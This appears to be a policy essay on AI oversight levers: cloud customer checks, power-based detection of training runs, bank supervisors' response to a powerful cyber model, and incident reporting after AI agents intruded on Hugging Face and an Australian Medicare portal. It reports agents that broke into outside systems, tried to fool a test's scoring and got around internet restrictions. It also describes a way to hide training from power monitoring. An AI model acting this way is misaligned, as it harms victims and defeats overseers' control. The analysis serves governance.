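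Companies objected that they couldn't tell what the rule would require. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argued that the definition of a covered service had no coherent scope and that the standards for checking customers were too vague. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the definition of a large AI model was broad and that the secretary would set its technical limits later.

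The proposal was also a poor fit for frontier AI. It would have made providers identify every foreign customer, including a student renting one server, but not an American company training the world's largest model. This is partly because the proposal, reproduced by Justia (2024), relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president control dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Congress would probably have to pass a law before the department could require the same checks on Americans.

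The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* appears to have stalled. The AGORA database still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. By then Trump had revoked Biden's AI order, which was the basis for the reports on AI training that the rule would require. Trump's 2021 order still supports the rule's identity checks, so the department could finish that part. It has instead put pressure on data centres through the chip export rule of November 2026, which gives them a reason to check for customers with Chinese parent companies but not for careless developers elsewhere.

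### What providers do by choice

Cloud providers already take some safety measures without a legal duty. They sell or give away security tools, monitor their machines for signs of fraud, and reserve the right to drop customers who break their terms of service. Microsoft went further in 2023 and publicly supported identity checks for customers who use large amounts of computing power. Microsoft's support may have been partly self-interested, since a company with a big compliance department can afford such checks more easily than a small rival can.

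Heim and colleagues describe closing accounts as a widely used form of enforcement. Most closures probably go unnoticed, but a few have been public. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler because Parler had not removed posts that encouraged violence. Parler was offline for about a month before it found another host.

A case from September 2025 is closer to what an AI authority might want. Microsoft disabled some of the storage and AI services that Israel's defence ministry was using, after the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it had investigated using its own business records, without reading the customer's files, and that the records supported parts of the report. A provider can therefore learn enough from its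 records to act, at least when somebody else tells it what to look for. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon.

In both cases the provider acted after a public scandal, and the customer could look for another supplier. Neither customer was training a frontier model. A frontier training run would be harder to move because few companies have tens of thousands of spare chips. A cut-off is therefore a stronger threat against a frontier developer, but a mistaken one would also do more damage. A provider could reduce that damage by pausing one workload while it asked the customer for an explanation.

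Officials who ask a cloud provider to cut off a developer also need a proper reason. Pressing the provider to do so because the developer criticised the government would raise the same constitutional problem as the *Vullo* case.

American providers that cooperate with Washington may lose foreign customers. A French developer that thinks its provider will report its training runs to the US government may move to a European provider that reports nothing. Heim and colleagues suggest that, among allies, the provider could report to the customer's own government, which might then share some information. This would make the scheme easier to accept but would require agreements between governments.

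### Providers that own a share of their customers

Many of the largest cloud providers are poorly placed to police AI developers independently, because they develop AI themselves or have invested in companies that do. Google trains its own frontier models in its own data centres, and Meta and xAI also run large data centres. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by late 2024. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after that company's restructuring in October 2025. The next month, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. If Microsoft cut off either developer, it would lose a major customer and reduce the value of its investment.

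Heim and colleagues warn that cloud providers and the AI developers they partner with have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. But a provider that competes with its customers may also be too eager to report them. Amazon invests in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models, so it could have had either incentive when it told White House officials about the Fable jailbreak in June 2026. Officials who receive a warning like this should test the claim themselves, whatever they think of the company's motives.

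A cloud provider with a stake in a developer may know more about it than an independent provider does. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff reported that some partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers gave the cloud companies access to the developers' sensitive technical and business information. An authority therefore has to choose between a well-informed provider with a stake in the developer and an independent one that sees only chips and power readings.

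For developers that own their data centres, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower protection and direct government inspections. A power meter could help, because an inspector could read it without trusting the company. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the repeated rhythm of training in a facility's total power use. In simulations where the operator claimed to be only running finished models and did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

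They also tried eight ways of hiding a run, and only one worked, which was to make the amount of work vary widely from step to step. This concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, an operator using this trick also needed roughly two to four times as much computing to get an equally good model.

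These results come from simulated data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cautions that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Kimpson and colleagues tested a different distinction, between training and the use of finished models, so a laboratory that falsely claimed to be modelling the climate might still be hard to catch. The authority also still needs the company's consent for an inspector to install the meter.

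The White House Accord does little to fill these gaps. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg drafted it, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for it among the guests. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) confirms that neither Microsoft nor Amazon had signed by 1 October, and it is unclear whether either has since. Signing would commit them to supervising their own models, but not to identifying cloud customers or reporting large training runs.

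### How financial supervisors responded to Mythos

Authorities have had more success with deployers, especially banks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company at first limited access to about 40 technology companies. Bank regulators had no power over Anthropic, but they could get banks to repair their systems before criminals had a similar tool.

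Republic World's *Treasury, Fed Warn Bank CEOs of Cyber Threats from Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called a meeting that same week with the heads of banks including Citigroup, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the danger and were defending themselves. The meeting was easy to arrange because most of the chief executives were already in Washington.

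Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reports that a month later a handful of the largest banks, which had been given Mythos, were finding hundreds or thousands of weaknesses of low or moderate severity. Mythos was good at combining several minor flaws into a serious one, so the banks could no longer leave the minor ones for later. They fixed some in days that might previously have waited weeks. Large banks also shared what they learned with smaller ones, which could not afford the model or lacked the computing power to use it.

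The meeting may have sped up this work, but a bank that has discovered a thousand flaws has little need for a minister to tell it to fix them. Access to the model was probably at least as important as the warning. The method worked so well here because officials were asking the banks to prevent losses that the banks themselves would have suffered.

Other countries used similar methods. Bug.hr's *Uzbuna među europskim i svjetskim regulatorima zbog Anthropica* reports that South Korea's financial authorities held emergency meetings with security chiefs from banks and insurers. The Bank of England and other British regulators consulted the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the country's signals intelligence agency, and planned to brief financial companies within two weeks. This let the regulators combine the agency's technical knowledge with their own influence over banks.

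According to CNA's *Canada regulator cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos in warning to banks*, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), Canada's banking regulator, emailed senior technology, security and risk officers at banks and insurers on 29 April. OSFI warned that models such as Mythos left much less time to deal with risks, and listed "sound practices" based on its existing guidance. The email created no new legal duty, but OSFI already supervises how banks manage technology risks, so an examiner could later ask what a bank had done about the warning.

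OSFI did not publish a bulletin on the subject until July, after Reuters had obtained the email and asked about it. Even then, OSFI withheld part of the text. Some secrecy is sensible when banks have unrepaired flaws, but outsiders cannot judge how demanding the advice was without the full text.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro zone's largest banks, told them in May to fix technical flaws faster, while American regulators had set no formal expectations, according to Pape (2026), in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*. But in mid-July euro-zone banks still had no access to Mythos, the tool that was helping American banks find the flaws, and the ECB could not give it to them.

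### When supervisors give up some of their leverage

In August 2026 two American regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, raised the standard their examiners must meet to criticise a bank. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that they wanted examiners to concentrate on material financial risks instead of procedures and documents. This could help security if it frees a bank's engineers from paperwork.

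Senator Elizabeth Warren thinks it will do the opposite. In FedScoop's *Financial agency rule changes leave banks open to cyber threats*, she objects that examiners may now act on a cyber weakness only if serious financial harm is "likely", not just possible. On her reading, an examiner could not formally require a bank to fix a flaw that gives attackers a 20% chance of emptying the bank's accounts this year. The Federal Reserve has adopted a similar limit for its enforcement actions.

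Most banks would fix such a flaw anyway. The change matters more for expensive precautions that mainly protect others, such as taking an old payment system offline for a week to replace software that other banks also depend on. A bank is more likely to take such precautions on informal advice if it thinks an examiner can eventually require them.

### Deployers without a strong supervisor

Security agencies also advise companies that no financial regulator supervises. In April 2024, agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly published guidance on deploying AI systems securely. A software company can ignore the guidance without breaking the law, but a customer or insurer may ask whether the company followed it. The guidance is most useful to companies that already want to be careful but don't know how.

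The best-known American guidance for deployers is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another part of the Commerce Department, published in January 2023. It is voluntary and divides the work into four functions. A hospital that used it for a diagnostic tool would:

- decide who is responsible for the tool ("govern");
- identify where staff use it and which patients it could harm ("map");
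- test how often it is wrong ("measure");
- decide whether to restrict, repair or stop using it ("manage").

NIST does not certify organisations that use the framework or require them to register, so it is hard to tell how many use it. Researchers can survey companies, but one company may say it follows the framework because it has tested its systems for years, and another because it has written a two-page policy. High reported uptake would therefore be weak evidence of safer use unless somebody also checked the companies' practices.

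Some legislators have given deployers a further reason to use NIST's guidance on generative AI. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with that guidance or a similar framework. A company that wants this defence has to keep evidence of what it did, which outsiders could also check.

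## What can authorities obtain in an emergency?

A bank can take weeks to repair its software after its supervisor warns it, but in an emergency officials may need help within hours from a company that has no legal duty to give it. Two cases from finance show what officials can obtain by bringing companies together, and two AI incidents from 2026 show what happened when companies decided for themselves whom to tell.

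### Fourteen firms and a failing fund

In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund, was close to collapse. It had borrowed heavily to bet on small price differences between bonds and had lost 52% since the start of the year. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that if LTCM defaulted, its more than 75 trading partners would all sell at once and some credit markets might stop working. But the Fed had no regulatory authority over the fund, as the New York bank's president, McDonough (1998), told Congress a week after the rescue. His testimony describes how it came together:

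- On Friday 18 September he called senior Wall Street figures, who all raised LTCM without being asked. The fund's partners offered to show the Fed their position.
- On Sunday a team from the New York Fed and the Treasury visited the fund and learned that its positions were much larger than other traders imagined.
- On Tuesday the Fed invited three firms with a strong interest in a solution, Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan. They added the Swiss bank UBS and drafted terms for a joint rescue, and 13 firms met that evening.
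- On Wednesday the talks stopped for about two hours while LTCM considered a rival offer, which fell through. After five more hours of negotiation, 14 firms agreed to take part and two declined.

The 14 firms put in $3.6 billion and took control of the fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk and the Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* (1999). The Fed gave the competing firms a meeting place, a neutral host and the facts about LTCM's positions. It offered no money or guarantees.

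McDonough insisted that no Fed official pressured anyone. Greenspan (1998), in *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management*, likewise said the Fed aimed to make an orderly outcome more likely. But in CNNfn's *LTCM bailout was Plan B* (1998), the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, who claimed inside knowledge, said the firms had planned to take over the fund and sell everything quickly until Greenspan urged them to change the plan. Either way, the Fed supervised several of the banks involved, and they would have wanted to stay on good terms with it.

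McDonough did not name the two firms that declined, but later accounts identify them as Bear Stearns and Crédit Agricole. They benefited from calmer markets without paying. The others stayed because they had a lot to lose. They contributed about $257 million each on average, and Druckenmiller thought that some firms would have lost as much as $800 million in a quick sale. For a firm facing that loss, an average contribution made sense if it raised the chance of avoiding the loss by more than 32 percentage points, even if the firm never got the money back. Each firm also knew that a few more refusals could end the deal.

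### Banks that promised to stay

In early 2009 western European banks owned much of the banking system in eastern Europe, and governments there feared that the banks would withdraw their money. Each bank had a reason to leave before the others did. Some had already written letters promising to stay in Hungary and Latvia, but the International Monetary Fund (IMF) considered these letters too general to show much commitment. The IMF's *Agreement with Banks Limits Crisis in Emerging Europe* (2009) describes the meetings that followed, known as the Vienna Initiative.

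The banks signed more definite letters for Romania and Serbia on 26 and 27 March, according to the Vienna Initiative's chronology. They promised to keep up their lending and to add capital to their local subsidiaries if stress tests showed a need. The organisers offered money as well as a meeting place. In May the IMF approved €12.9 billion for Romania, and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development invested more than €430 million in the eastern subsidiaries of one bank, UniCredit. The banks' promises applied only while each country kept to its IMF programme. A bank that stayed could therefore expect its rivals and the public lenders to stay as well.

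That October, the IMF concluded that the banks had kept their money in the region. The IMF was not neutral, because it had helped to run the scheme, but lending data for 19 countries support its conclusion. Countries with IMF programmes usually received less foreign bank lending than their economies seemed to justify, but those that also took part in the Vienna Initiative did not. The banks' promises were temporary. The EBRD reported in 2010 that the participants in Serbia had agreed to ease them gradually as the economy recovered.

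In both cases, the companies would have lost money in a collapse, and each was more willing to act if the others did. An AI developer whose agent has broken into another organisation's system also wants the agent to stop. But it may not want to tell the victim, open its records or delay its next model, because these steps can bring lawsuits and help its rivals. A government that calls developers together can therefore expect quick help with stopping an attack, but less help with these other steps.

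### Who told whom in 2026

Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, discovered the attack before OpenAI did. The agents were most active from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Willison (2026), reports that OpenAI realised this when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some of its login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

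OpenAI could have found out earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May, and that the company did not stop the test after an alert in June.

The second case took much longer to become public. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails the government later gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an inbox for security tips from the public.

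| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents got in** | Mainly 11–13 July | 19 June |
| **OpenAI knew** | 20 July | By 12 August |
| **The victim knew** | By 16 July, without OpenAI's help | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| **The public knew that OpenAI was responsible** | 21 July | 24 September |

OpenAI took a day to admit responsibility in the first case and 29 days to notify the victim in the second. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the longer gap to "validating and investigating the facts". Another likely reason is that Hugging Face had already gone public, while nobody outside OpenAI knew about the Medicare intrusion. Two cases are too few to confirm this, and reviewing billions of runs is bound to be slow. But Australian law let OpenAI decide whether to notify the victim, so nobody could force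 it to do so sooner.

On 16 September, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting such incidents, with six examples. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that the Medicare case was not among them. Cases that affect an outside organisation go on OpenAI's "Slow Track", under which it intends to publish a first notice "as soon as possible", on a schedule it decides itself.

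The Australian government was slow too. Staff at Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it only nine days after the email arrived. According to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

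### How outsiders got to investigate

Within days of OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, other AI executives demanded details. Fortune reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but had given no date. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, with a separate analysis by METR and Redwood Research.

The two groups had access because OpenAI invited them. It gave them about 1,300 records of agents at work, including the agents' unedited written reasoning, and let them talk to its staff. From this, the groups found that the agents behind the attack were mainly trying to find out how a test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. Many press reports had wrongly described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers.

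But OpenAI limited their review to 7–13 July. That excluded the missed warnings in May and June and everything the company did after the attack, which a government would most want an outsider to examine. When an aircraft crashes in the United States, by contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board decides what to investigate and can subpoena records.

### What would a reporting duty have changed?

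If Australia had had a 72-hour deadline like New York's, running from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare intrusion by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. California's 15-day deadline would have brought the report forward by 14 days. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the intrusion.

The intrusion might not have counted under either law, though. New York's law mostly covers only severe harm, but the Medicare agent read some unpublished statistics and program files and created a small test file on the server. The Next Web reports that the European duty may not cover the internal OpenAI model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, and the Medicare agent was also internal. A duty that covered cases like these would have to include unreleased models and intrusions that do little damage.

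Earlier notice would still have been useful, because anyone else who found the flaw in the portal could have exploited it. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, claimed in November that the usual time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use by attackers had fallen from two and a half years to about ten hours. If he is even roughly right, 72 hours is usually more than enough time for attackers to start using a newly discovered flaw.

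OpenAI reasonably wanted to check the facts first, and a reporting duty can allow for that by having companies report in stages. The European Union's NIS2 directive on network security requires companies in important sectors to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. The early warning can be short and uncertain. On that timetable, OpenAI could have warned Services Australia in mid-August while it continued to investigate.

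A duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion because it chose to search its old records. If such a search is likely to lead to prosecution, the next company may not do one. The Australian government's review of the incident includes recommendations that could encourage these searches and others that could discourage them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes its advice to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" and to explore legal protection for companies that disclose incidents. The review also recommends that officials consider a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm. These recommendations are compatible only if a company knows how far the protection goes before it reports.

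The Australian government has accepted the recommendations and plans to introduce a bill in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A company that expects to report breaches anyway has reason to welcome such a duty, because its rivals would have to report theirs too.

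### Pauses that nobody ordered

On 18 August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September, after an agent in training had got around its internet restrictions, the company announced a much broader pause. It would stop other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic, which had found intrusions by its own models, stopped its outside cyber tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

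Developers can stop expensive work when they want to. When officials ask for a pause just after an incident, the company may already have reason to pause, since another attack would damage its reputation and expose it to lawsuits. OpenAI had also seen Anthropic receive a government order in June, which gave it another reason to show that it could restrain itself.

But OpenAI decided both what to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to start again. A government that wanted a say in the restart would have to ask for it early, while the company still needed help or goodwill.

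### Powers held in reserve

If a company refuses to help, officials may still be able to compel it by law. In the United States, the main candidate is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of other work and lets the government demand information about industries that matter to national defence. Most of the act expires unless Congress periodically renews it.

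President Biden used the information power for AI in October 2023. His executive order told companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report on their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department began collecting answers in early 2024, and that September it proposed a rule to require quarterly reports. It never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

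Under this scheme, the government could compel a company to describe its security but not to improve it. It could obtain the results of tests the company had already run, but it could not order more tests or a delayed release. The penalty for wilfully refusing to answer was at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. For a large developer, the threat of prison for individual managers would have mattered more than the fine.

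The power over government orders is also a poor fit, because Congress designed it to get things made, such as tanks or ventilators. An official could perhaps use it to give the government priority access to a cloud provider's computers, but it would be an odd way to make a developer stop using its own computers.

In Europe, Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and other information from the provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission first used this power in August 2026. It must state the purpose of its request and set a deadline, and it can fine a provider that ignores the request or gives a misleading answer. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it.

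This is much stronger than the American reporting scheme, but it is better suited to an investigation than to an emergency. The Commission has to know what to ask and whom. On 18 July it could not have sent OpenAI a useful question about Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not yet know it was involved. The Commission could fine a company for a bad answer, but only long after the attack had ended. And if the agents run on an unreleased model, the developer can argue that the Act does not apply.

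### What has to exist beforehand

Suppose an AI agent is moving through a water company's network at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, and the company suspects it comes from a particular developer. Officials would need someone at the developer who could check this and, if necessary, stop the agent. Cutting off the developer's cloud computing would be a much cruder way to stop it. Officials would also need the developer's records of the agent's actions and someone who could tell whether the developer's explanation made sense.

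Each of these needs some preparation. The Medicare case shows what happens without it.

| What officials need | What existed in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Named contacts** on both sides, at any hour | Testing bodies know the developers' safety staff; state and EU law provide channels for formal reports |
| **A secure channel** for details of security flaws | Some agreements allow tests in classified settings, but they cover testing, not incidents |
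| **Legal cover** for companies that share information | Partial protection in the US and Australia, written mainly with outside attackers in mind |
| **Exercises** | At least two American ones in 2024 |
| **Staff who can judge a technical answer** | UK AISI has them; the American testing centre and the Australian institute have much less money |

Contacts are the easiest of these to arrange. Australia already had a National Cyber Security Coordinator. The Australian Government's *Securing our future* (2026), published eight days before the agent got into the portal, lists the post among its achievements. HeadTopics reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman in early September, about a week before OpenAI sent its email. The two sides could therefore reach each other at the highest level, but the notice went to a public inbox. A developer needs a list of whom to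 call in each country, and the people on it need deputies for nights and weekends.

Legal protection for companies that share information is harder to arrange. A 2015 American law protects them from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, but it lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and was then extended only briefly. Australia limits how officials can use what a company tells the Cyber Security Coordinator about an attack. Both laws were designed for victims and bystanders, and it is less clear how much they protect a company whose own AI agent is the intruder. That company's lawyers may tell it to say as little as possible during the hours when officials most need to hear from it. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic gives lawyers another reason for caution.

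CISA, the American cyber-defence agency, ran its first exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024, with more than 50 experts from government and industry. It held a second that September and published a guide to sharing information in January 2025. Both exercises took place before agents could break into other companies by themselves. A new exercise could test whether a developer can identify its own agent from a victim's records. This took OpenAI several days in July, even though it had Hugging Face's disclosure. The exercise would also show officials how long a warning takes to reach a minister.

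Expertise takes the longest to build. The New York Fed was able to send LTCM a team that understood the fund's positions by the end of a Sunday visit. Australia's AI Safety Institute has A$30 million and no statutory powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. The government relied on OpenAI to explain what OpenAI's agent had done. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports doubts about who will have the skills to test models and investigate incidents under the planned law. Until Australia has people with those skills, it could ask UK AISI to help read a developer's records, but it would need the developer's permission to share them and should get that permission before an incident.
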